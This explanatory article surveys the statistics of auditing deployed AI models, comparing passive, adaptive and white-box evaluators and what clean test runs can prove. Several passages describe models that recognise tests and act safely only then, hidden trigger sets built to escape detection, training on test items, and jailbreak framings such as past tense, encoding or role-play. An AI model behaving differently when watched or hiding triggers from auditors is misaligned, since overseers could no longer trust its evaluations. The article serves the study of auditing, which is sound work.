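# Passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators: what each kind of access lets an auditor learn about a deployed AI model

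## What an auditor wants to know, and the kinds of access

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. The auditor may work for the developer, belong to a firm the developer hires, or be an independent regulator or journalist. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes retrospective audits, which examine what a system has already done, from prospective audits, which take place before release or test the system on situations that have not yet come up. A prospective auditor has to infer how the model will behave in real use from a limited number of observations made under test conditions.

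Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing can therefore still occur daily after deployment.

Test questions may also differ in kind from the ones users ask, and a larger test would not fix this. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives two examples in which the difference is accidental. Developers test a language model on a benchmark with hardly any toxic prompts, but some of its users write in toxic language most of the time. Engineers test a self-driving car on data with little snow, but the buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Some models can also tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. OpenAI,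 in a post on situational awareness, reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests that rely on observed behaviour.

### Two distributions and one risk

Srivastava's paper calls the distribution of test inputs the evaluation distribution and the distribution of inputs in real use the deployment distribution. A loss between 0 and 1 measures how bad each answer is. The auditor wants to know the deployment risk, which is the model's expected loss over the deployment distribution.

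Now suppose that an unsafe model answers most inputs exactly as a safe one would, and behaves differently only on the rest. Those remaining inputs form the trigger set. Write ε for the probability that an input falls in the trigger set under evaluation, and δ for the same probability under deployment. (For Srivastava ε is strictly a ceiling and δ a floor, but it is simpler to treat both as exact values.) Then

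risk = δ × (loss on triggers) + (1 − δ) × (loss elsewhere).

The loss gap L is the difference between the two losses. If the loss is higher on triggers, the formula rearranges to the loss on other inputs plus δL, so δL is the loss an auditor overlooks by mistaking the unsafe model for the safe one. The formula does not contain ε, but ε governs how often an auditor who draws m random test inputs will encounter a trigger.

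Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of evaluation inputs (ε = 0.001) and 10% of deployment inputs (δ = 0.1), where a failure has loss 1 (L = 1) and every other answer has loss 0. Its deployment risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, while a safe model, which never fails, has a risk of 0. The unsafe model's expected loss on the evaluation distribution is only 0.001, so an auditor who measured that figure perfectly and took it for the deployment risk would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. A random test of 1,000 evaluation inputs contains, on average, one input that triggers a failure, while a million real requests contain about 100,000.

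Srivastava's set-up is simpler than real models. He assumes that safe and unsafe models are indistinguishable outside the trigger set. In his main theorems he also assumes that their answers never overlap inside it, so the auditor can identify the model with one trigger query. But a language model samples its answers at random, and the same question can produce many refusals and then a usable recipe. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. They find many queries for which this probability is small (below 0.01, say) but not zero. A sharp trigger set is the limiting case in which every elicitation probability is 0 or 1.

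The formula also requires the average loss on triggers to be the same in tests and in use. That holds in the example by construction, but it could fail if only the milder triggers reach a test set. Srivastava also builds his unsafe models to be as hard to catch as possible, and he says his results do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

### Detecting, estimating, certifying

"Is the model safe?" can stand for three different tasks, which need different amounts of evidence.

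Detecting means finding, by any method, at least one input on which the model fails. For the most serious behaviours, this may be all anyone needs to know. Jones and colleagues give the example of instructions for making chlorine gas, and note that even one failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high.

Estimating means putting a number on the failure rate or the deployment risk, to within an allowed error ε_R, with at most a probability η that the estimate misses by more. An auditor who finds ten failures by searching for them has shown that failures exist, but can't infer a rate from them because the inputs are not a random sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study from OpenAI, estimates rates by taking de-identified conversations from earlier deployments, having a new model write the next reply, and counting the misbehaviour. The developer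 can then state an expected rate before release and compare it with what users encounter. The study leaves to traditional evaluations the task of stress-testing a model in situations that real traffic would almost never contain.

An audit's findings also depend on which quantity the auditor estimates. Jones and colleagues distinguish the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose probability of eliciting the behaviour exceeds some threshold, from the aggregate risk, which is the chance that a whole run of queries produces the behaviour at least once. Suppose a run has 10,000 queries, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing out a dangerous answer. The behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above 1 in 10,000, but the aggregate risk is about 63%.

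Estimating is not always the harder of the two tasks. An auditor can estimate a failure rate to within 0.01 and still miss a failure that matters, because that estimate is too coarse to distinguish a model that fails on one input in a thousand from one that never fails.

Certifying means showing that no failure exists. Outputs alone cannot show this unless the auditor has tried every input, or can justify an assumption that ties the untried inputs to the tried ones. If the model's answers are random, even trying every input once is not enough. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a modern system has too many possible inputs to be understood completely by querying. A test that finds no failures does support an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated level of confidence. OpenAI calculates that an event needs a true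 rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled conversations. A failure rate just under 0.003% is therefore still quite possible after 100,000 conversations without a failure, and at a billion requests a day it would produce nearly 30,000 failures daily.

How to interpret a clean run then depends on where the burden of proof lies. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. A clean run, however short, leaves a presumption of safety in place, but the same run may be far too short to overturn a presumption that the model is unsafe.

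### Passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators

Srivastava defines three types of auditor. A passive evaluator draws m inputs independently from the evaluation distribution, observes the model's outputs and estimates the deployment risk. An adaptive evaluator also sees only outputs, but chooses each query based on earlier answers and may go outside the evaluation distribution. Neither has access to the deployment distribution.

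A white-box evaluator uses a probe to inspect the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. In practice, a probe is usually a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, to predict whether some internal state is present. Srivastava says this evaluator also "may access samples" from the deployment distribution. He matches his three types of evaluator to three of the four levels of access that Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) set out in *Outcome Indistinguishability*.

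Black-box access is access to inputs and outputs only, so both passive and adaptive evaluators have it. Some writers, such as Cen and Alur, use the term more narrowly, to mean that the auditor can choose which queries to observe the system on, which a passive evaluator can't do. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) also distinguishes an evaluator who sees only the outputs on a test set from one who can query the model on further inputs. He notes that the developer may have trained the model on the test set, so good answers there might not carry over to fresh inputs.

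Computer scientists had long compared random samples with chosen queries in property testing, the study of how few of a function's values a tester must see to tell whether the function has some property or is far from having it. In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011) credit the random-sample version to Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron. A tester that chooses its queries can need far fewer values. Suppose it must test whether a function splits n-dimensional space along a flat boundary, with inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution. It needs roughly √n random samples, but the number of chosen queries it needs does not grow with n, according to results that Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) collect in *Testable Testing*.

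### Three questions about access

The classification into passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators combines three separate questions, so the categories don't form a single scale. The questions are who chooses the inputs, what the auditor sees of the model, and whether the auditor has inputs from real deployment.

Chen and colleagues place non-adaptive testing between drawing inputs at random and choosing them fully adaptively. A non-adaptive tester fixes the whole list of queries before seeing any answer, as an auditor does when running a list of hand-written test prompts once.

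Auditors can also see more or less of the model. Grey-box access, which might include output probabilities, falls between seeing only the outputs and having full access to the parameters.

An auditor can have real deployment inputs without seeing inside the model. Casper and colleagues class deployment details as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests, and keep this separate from access to the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the same scheme, in which white-box access includes grey-box access, grey-box includes black-box, and outside-the-box access is separate. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also separate access to the model from information about it, and add the time the evaluator gets as a third category.

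Papers also define these labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployment's logs, system prompts and records of tool use but no access to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues use the same term for a partial view of the model's inner workings. Two auditors could therefore both truthfully report grey-box access when the model's outputs are the only thing they can both see.

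The table gives an example for each combination that occurs in practice. An auditor who may choose inputs can also draw them at random.

| Example auditor | Who chooses the inputs | What the auditor sees of the model | Real deployment inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that scores a model on a random test set | Chance, under the evaluation distribution | Outputs | No |
| Outside evaluator with query access before release | The auditor | Outputs | No |
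| Team that replays past user conversations through a new model | Earlier users, by random draw from the logs | Outputs | Yes |
| Company that runs a product on another firm's model | The auditor, or the company's users | Outputs | Yes |
| Academic group with a model whose parameters anyone can download | The auditor | Parameters and activations | No |
| Developer that examines its own model in use | The auditor, or the developer's users | Parameters and activations | Yes |

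Srivastava's passive and adaptive evaluators fill the top two rows. His white-box evaluator covers both bottom rows, because he allows it deployment samples but doesn't include them in the definition. His theorem about white-box auditing does require them, though. If a white-box auditor with deployment samples outperforms a passive one, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking inside the model and how much came from the samples.

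His scheme does not cover the middle rows, where OpenAI's replay study belongs. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI holds the weights of its own models, but the method uses only their replies. The inputs come from users of earlier models, so they closely approximate the next deployment distribution but are not a sample of it. Both teams in the running example see only outputs, but if the approximation were perfect, the team replaying conversations would meet a trigger in one input out of ten, compared with one in a thousand for the team with the random test set.

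## The passive evaluator: what random samples can show

In the running example, each input that a passive evaluator draws misses the trigger set with probability 0.999. The draws are independent, so over m samples the probabilities multiply:

P(no trigger in m samples) = (1 − ε)^m.

This comes to about 0.86 for 150 samples and 0.37 for 1,000. An auditor who runs 1,000 random tests on the unsafe model therefore has more than one chance in three of seeing nothing wrong.

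An auditor needs 1/ε draws on average to find the first trigger, which is 1,000 here. This average is a poor basis for planning because the number needed varies so much. Half of auditors would find a trigger within 693 draws, but one in twenty would still not have found one after nearly 3,000.

To plan a test, the auditor chooses an acceptable probability η of missing the failure and works out how large m must be. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), the chance of a miss is at most e^(−mε). That falls to η once

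m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

For ε = 0.001, Srivastava calculates that 2,996 samples give a 95% chance of detection and 4,606 give 99%. He states in his theorem that detection "requires" this many, but he proves only that they are enough. Solving (1 − ε)^m = η exactly gives 2,995 and 4,603, so the error hardly matters in practice. Detecting a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples, while raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

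This calculation holds only if the model fails every time it receives a trigger input. If a trigger produces the failure in only one answer out of ten, the chance of a failure per sample drops to 0.0001, and an auditor needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### What a clean run rules out

An auditor who has seen n clean answers can use the same formula in reverse. A model with failure rate p would produce a clean run with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 20 is about 3. A model with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once. So if n samples contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is known as the "rule of three".

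If a model produces no failures on n randomly sampled prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is 0.57% after 520 prompts with no failures and 0.14% after 2,100. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because the rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to the person or program that scores a model's answers,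 because if the scorer catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the test inputs came from. Kaur shows this with an extreme case, in which failures occur only on inputs that are very rare in testing but make up almost all of real use. Any number of clean tests is then compatible with a deployment failure rate close to 1. In the running example, an auditor who happened to see 3,000 clean answers could conclude with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.1%, but would learn nothing about δ.

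### The error that no passive auditor can avoid

Srivastava's theorem quantifies this as a minimum error for passive evaluators. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the theorem's proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, a standard technique, and a reader can check each step.

The method starts with a safe and an unsafe model that differ only on triggers. The auditor knows both models and only has to work out which one is giving the answers. This is easier than a real audit, where many other models are possible, so any error the auditor can't avoid in this simpler task is also unavoidable in a real audit.

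Total variation distance measures how different the two models look in a single test. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The models can differ on a random test input only if that input is a trigger, so the distance for one test is at most ε.

When both models receive the same list of m inputs, their answers can all match if the list contains no trigger, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^m. The distance between the two complete records is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m.

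The models' deployment risks differ by δL. Suppose a fair coin decides which model the auditor gets. If the auditor's estimate is closer to the wrong model's risk, it misses by at least half the gap, or δL/2. Even the best possible rule picks the wrong model with probability (1 − distance)/2, which is at least (1 − ε)^m / 2. Multiplying the two gives

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

This is an average over the coin toss, so the error for at least one of the two models must be this large.

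In the running example with m = 150, where the true risk is either 0 or 0.1, the bound is 0.025 × 0.86, or about 0.0215. No statistical method can get below this bound using 150 random test answers.

The true minimum for the average error is higher still, at about 0.043, twice Srivastava's figure. In 86% of runs no trigger comes up, so the auditor has the same evidence whichever model is being tested and has to report the same number. That number's distances from 0 and from 0.1 add up to at least 0.1, so the average error in these runs is at least 0.05. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.86 gives the minimum of 0.043 across all runs.

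More samples reduce his bound to about 0.009 at m = 1,000 and 0.001 at m = 2,996, but only if the auditor knows both models and how often users will meet a trigger. With a large enough random test, a real auditor can find a trigger and learn that the model is unsafe, but still can't estimate δ from that finding.

### How much a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur asks the related question of how far a clean result should change an auditor's mind. The paper is partly a reply to critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless.

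Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the model produces harmful output at rate p, and under "acceptable risk" at a lower rate rp. The examples mostly set r to one half, because safety reports commonly claim that a new model has halved the rate of harm. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety, the best possible result is a clean sheet, which multiplies the odds by

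[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

Rescoring or regrouping the same answers cannot raise the limit on what an auditor can learn from them. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 44%.

An auditor needs roughly ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)) clean samples to reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value. If an acceptable model never fails, as in the running example, r is 0 and this is the detection formula with τ in place of η. If r is one half, the auditor needs twice as many samples as when r is 0.

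Kaur then fixes the largest affordable number of independent trials, N, and solves for the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can still meet the standard:

p_min ≈ ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 trials, a passive benchmark cannot even halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 72,000 prompts. How far the odds should have to fall depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts with no harmful response at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

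The table gives Kaur's figures for how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test with no failures if the prompts were independent.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
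| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur compares eight widely used test suites with these requirements. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a misleading clean run below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. At 0.1%, the rate in the running example, 2,995 prompts are needed, but the largest suite has only 2,100. A model with this lower harm rate would have a clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time.

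Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. If the harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that a suite detects the improvement ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

These are sample-size calculations that assume harm rates based on published estimates. Kaur did not run any models on the suites. Kaur also acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

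Real test suites are probably weaker than the table suggests, because their prompts are not independent. Many are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will tend to refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction reduces the effective sample to 29% of its actual size. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

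Published results can also leave the unit of measurement unclear. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

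Kaur claims that at a harm rate of 1%, zero failures in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. Both results are evidence of safety at that rate, because a model with elevated risk should fail about five times. Having one failure divides the odds of elevated risk by about 7, and having none divides them by about 14. When harm is rarer than about 0.27%, a single failure becomes evidence of danger, and below about 0.13% it is stronger evidence than zero failures. One reproducible failure is also enough to show that the model can produce the harmful output at all, while a failure-free run of any practical length is almost no evidence that it can't.

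Kaur extends the same reasoning to adaptive testing, where the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a procedure succeeds against a dangerous model than against an acceptable one. If an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to lower the odds as much, assuming harm rates of 0.1% for a dangerous model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would not change the odds. These percentages are only illustrative. Testers usually publish only an attack success rate, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons of these rates often fail to support the conclusions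 people draw about which system is safer.

Kaur's extension has two practical conditions. First, a campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. Second, the testers must measure how often their procedure succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. For Kaur, the most important open question about the boundary is whether adaptive testing needs fewer trials as harm becomes rarer.

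### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A test in which every answer is safe might still contain signs of risk, because some queries come closer than others to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues tried to use these signs to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

The direct way to measure a query's elicitation probability is to sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour. Most of the experiments used a method that needs less computation, which fixes one harmful sentence and calculates the chance that the model would write exactly that sentence. This method requires grey-box access because it uses the model's output probabilities. A passive evaluator who sees only text would have to sample repeatedly.

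Next they look at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They find that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the top query in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6 in size. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the top query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−4.5, and the top query in 100,000 about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400.

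Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, and extend the line to make the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers some support for using a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a tail of this shape. They expect the Gumbel in particular because of an analogy with the scaling laws of model training and because it fits.

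They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler curve fitted to all the queries. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases and the simpler curve did so in 72%. This difference is important because an underestimate falsely reassures a developer.

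The method also worked in a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. On those questions, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no test query had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that many harmful requests have a low but non-zero probability of eliciting a harmful answer. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74% had done so at least once. The share also rose for the other models, to between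 18% and 99.5%. An automated judge scored the answers, and with this many samples even rare mistakes could inflate the results. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm.

Angell and colleagues also estimate these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change mathematically. An auditor without access to the model's internals could not do this.

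Forecasting works only if the test contains queries that come close to failure. In the running example, a test of 150 inputs has an 86% chance of including no trigger. The ten highest scores then all belong to ordinary queries, on which the safe and unsafe models have identical elicitation probabilities, so both get the same forecast. Srivastava's bound therefore applies even to an auditor who sees exact output probabilities. The method suits dangers that increase gradually from one query to the next, such as a recipe that the model usually refuses to give, but it cannot extrapolate from ordinary queries to a hidden switch.

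Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the running example, triggers are 100 times as common in deployment as in the test, so the forecast would be wrong even if the test included some. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

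### When the model has seen the test

All of these calculations treat test inputs as fresh draws. A company can undermine that assumption without making the model any safer in use.

Suppose an auditor draws inputs from a public pool of 10,000 test items, ten of which trigger a failure. If the company trains the model to answer those ten safely, the failure rate on the pool falls to zero. Later tests from the pool will find no failures, whatever their size, while real users may still meet failures in nearly 10% of their requests. As the auditor runs more tests, the rule of three will give a lower upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the pool. A developer can also train a model on public test items by accident, when they end up in the text it collects for training.

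Training can have this effect even if it doesn't cover the exact test items. Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety, where a model refuses particular wordings, from structural safety, where it avoids the harm however someone asks. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur therefore recommends publishing a model's results on kinds of attack its developer has not seen alongside its results on familiar ones. Much worse results on the unseen kinds would suggest that the model has learned to pass familiar tests without learning to avoid the harm.

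Kaur also proposes that independent bodies keep test items under controlled access. This protects the items until an auditor uses them. If the auditor sends them through the company's servers, the company may be able to record them, and a second test with the same items would be less useful.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, even one with new questions. Kaur found that prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble real user queries. This uniformity could make a test easier to spot, but the real queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from genuine attacks. If the unsafe model in the running example recognised nine out of ten trigger items as tests and answered them safely, its failure rate under evaluation would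 drop to 0.01%, and a 95% chance of detecting a failure would require about 30,000 samples instead of 3,000. If it recognised the whole session as a test and behaved safely throughout, its answers would no longer be independent trials, and more prompts wouldn't show how it behaves in use.

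## The adaptive evaluator: when choosing the questions helps

Kaur leaves open whether adaptive testing needs fewer trials as harm becomes rarer. The answer depends on what the auditor knows in advance about where the failures lie.

Suppose that every input is a number between 0 and 1, and that the model fails on all inputs above some cutoff. The number might stand for the length of a conversation, if the model stops refusing dangerous requests once a conversation is long enough. The auditor knows that there is a single cutoff, that the model is safe on input 0 and that it fails on input 1. The auditor can then find the cutoff by binary search, starting with a query at 0.5. If the model's answer is safe, the cutoff lies above 0.5, and if the model fails, the cutoff lies below. Either way, the query halves the range of possible cutoffs. After ten such queries, the range is 1/1,024 of its original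 length, so the auditor has located the cutoff to within 0.001.

With random sampling, the auditor learns only that the cutoff lies between the highest safe input and the lowest failing input in the sample. For m samples drawn uniformly at random, that gap is about 2/m on average, so it takes around 2,000 samples to shrink it to 0.001. Choosing all the inputs in advance is not much better, since the auditor still needs about 1,000 evenly spaced inputs.

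If the cutoff is 0.999 and test inputs are evenly distributed, the model fails on 0.1% of them, as in the running example. The first nine queries of the binary search (0.5, 0.75 and so on) get safe answers, and the tenth, at about 0.99902, produces a failure. The auditor then knows ε is between about 0.1% and 0.2%. But δ is still unknown, because the search doesn't measure how often real users send inputs above the cutoff.

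The adaptive auditor needs fewer queries because it knows there is only one cutoff, so a safe answer at 0.5 shows that every input below 0.5 is also safe. If the failures instead occupied a band 0.001 wide somewhere in the middle, with both ends safe, a safe answer at 0.5 would clear only a small stretch around it and would not show which side the band is on. The auditor would then need about 1,000 evenly spaced queries to be sure of finding the band.

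The search also takes more queries when the model's answers are random. If the model fails only one time in ten above the cutoff, the auditor has to send each query 44 times to have a 99% chance of seeing a failure. Ten steps then take up to 440 queries, which is still far fewer than random sampling would need with answers this unreliable.

Knowing which kinds of question are likely to contain triggers can help even when the auditor doesn't adapt. Suppose all the triggers in the running example are medical questions, which make up 1% of evaluation inputs. One medical question in ten is then a trigger, so an auditor who asks 29 random medical questions has a 95% chance of finding one. Reaching the same chance with random questions of all kinds would take 2,995. But if the auditor has guessed the wrong category, they learn nothing from 29 clean answers about the other 99% of inputs.

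### Searching for failures in practice

A language model that gets one question wrong tends to get similar questions wrong. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) use this pattern in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, where one language model tests another. The evaluating model starts with the target's answers to an existing test set, writes a profile of the target's apparent weaknesses, and uses the profile to write new questions. It then uses the answers to guide further rounds. Automated investigator agents in blind audits follow a similar loop.

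Brown and colleagues report hundreds of tasks on which leading models fail systematically, about ten times as many as earlier work found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, associated quantum computing too strongly with artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's o3-mini tended to make things up when the prompt repeated a fabrication.

One experiment tested whether a model's forecasts obey the laws of probability. The probability that two events both happen should equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The evaluating model started from the ten forecasts in a fixed test set that broke this rule most badly and wrote similar questions. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote the questions, inconsistency scores were about twice as high as on the fixed set. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on Llama-3.1-70B's questions and 0.62 on DeepSeek-R1's. The score therefore depends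 on the question writer as well as the model under test, and neither figure estimates how often GPT-4o contradicts itself in ordinary use.

A more systematic method followed in 2026. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, arrange test questions in a tree. From any question, a generating model can write either a question on a new topic or a close variant of the old one. To decide where to continue, the method gives each question a score:

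score = f/n + β√(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of follow-up questions already tried from that question, f is how many of them the target got wrong, and N is the number tried from its parent in the tree. The first term favours questions that have led to failures, and the second favours questions with few follow-ups so far. The constant β sets the balance between them. With β = 1 and N = 20, a question with five failures in ten follow-ups scores about 1.05, while one with no failures in two follow-ups scores about 1.22, so the method would try the second question next.

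Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to between 71% and 90% of the questions that ProbeLLM wrote, depending on the benchmark that supplied the starting questions. The range was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, two earlier automated methods. Huang and colleagues also grouped the failures by common cause. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they found 11 groups, compared with two among its failures on existing benchmarks. The average test case cost less than $0.10.

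These error rates do not show how much the search gained by adapting, because GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and a strong model can write hard questions without seeing earlier answers. The method also concentrates on questions with a checkable answer, which leaves out many of the dangerous behaviours a safety auditor looks for.

Two other studies compare adaptive and random selection within the same system, and both find smaller gains than in the cutoff example. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tested meeting assistants for claims that the meeting transcript did not support. Adaptive selection found a failure in 7.1% of probes, and random selection found one in 2.9%. At those rates, the first failure takes about 14 probes on average with adaptive selection and 34 with random selection. *SecProbe* (2026) generates cybersecurity tasks to measure coding agents' ability. Starting from the same 150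 tasks, it reached its target precision after 244 tasks when it adapted and 328 when it generated tasks at random.

An adaptive evaluator can also mistake a one-off error for a pattern. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which tests AI agents, checks for this with "sibling tasks", which keep the condition that seems to have caused a failure but change the subject, the data or the output format. If the agent makes the same mistake again, that is evidence that the condition caused it. Across 22 agent configurations, the study collected 1,244 explained failures and 536 descriptions of failure types.

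Adaptive selection is less reliable for estimating a failure rate, because the questions are no longer a random sample. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, warns that the chosen questions may not represent the full benchmark, and that the scores then need correcting. One correction is to give less weight to answers to questions the auditor was more likely to pick. In the medical example, an auditor who finds that 10% of medical questions cause failures can multiply that rate by 1%, the share of questions that are medical, to get their contribution to the overall failure rate.

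Even with such corrections, choosing the questions does not always save effort. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a new model's score on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to decide what to ask next. They compared several selection rules by how quickly each narrowed the uncertainty about the score. On their synthetic data, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the more adaptive rules.

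*ProEval* (2026) also starts from other models' results, but its search can depart from them because a new model may have weaknesses of its own. Any such search has little information to guide it until it finds a failure or a near miss. In ProbeLLM's formula, f is zero for every question until the target gets one wrong, so the method picks the question it has explored least.

### Triggers with no pattern

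Srivastava's theorem about adaptive evaluators covers the case where one answer never gives a clue to another. A hash function assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the unsafe model misbehaves on inputs whose number is below ε. The function is drawn at random from an "m-wise independent" family, meaning the numbers for any m different inputs behave like independent random draws. An auditor who knows the numbers for m − 1 inputs therefore learns nothing from them about the number for any other input.

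Polynomials provide such a family. Two points determine a straight line, but one point leaves its height everywhere else undetermined. Similarly, m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1, but any m − 1 points leave its value elsewhere undetermined. The construction uses arithmetic in a finite field, where each possible value is equally likely. To withstand 1,000 queries, a model would have to store 1,000 random coefficients, which is very little for a model with billions of parameters.

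The auditor may know how the trigger set was built, but not which function the model uses. Each new query then hits the trigger set with probability ε, whatever the earlier answers were. Repeating an old query doesn't help, so the probability of at least one hit in m queries is at most mε.

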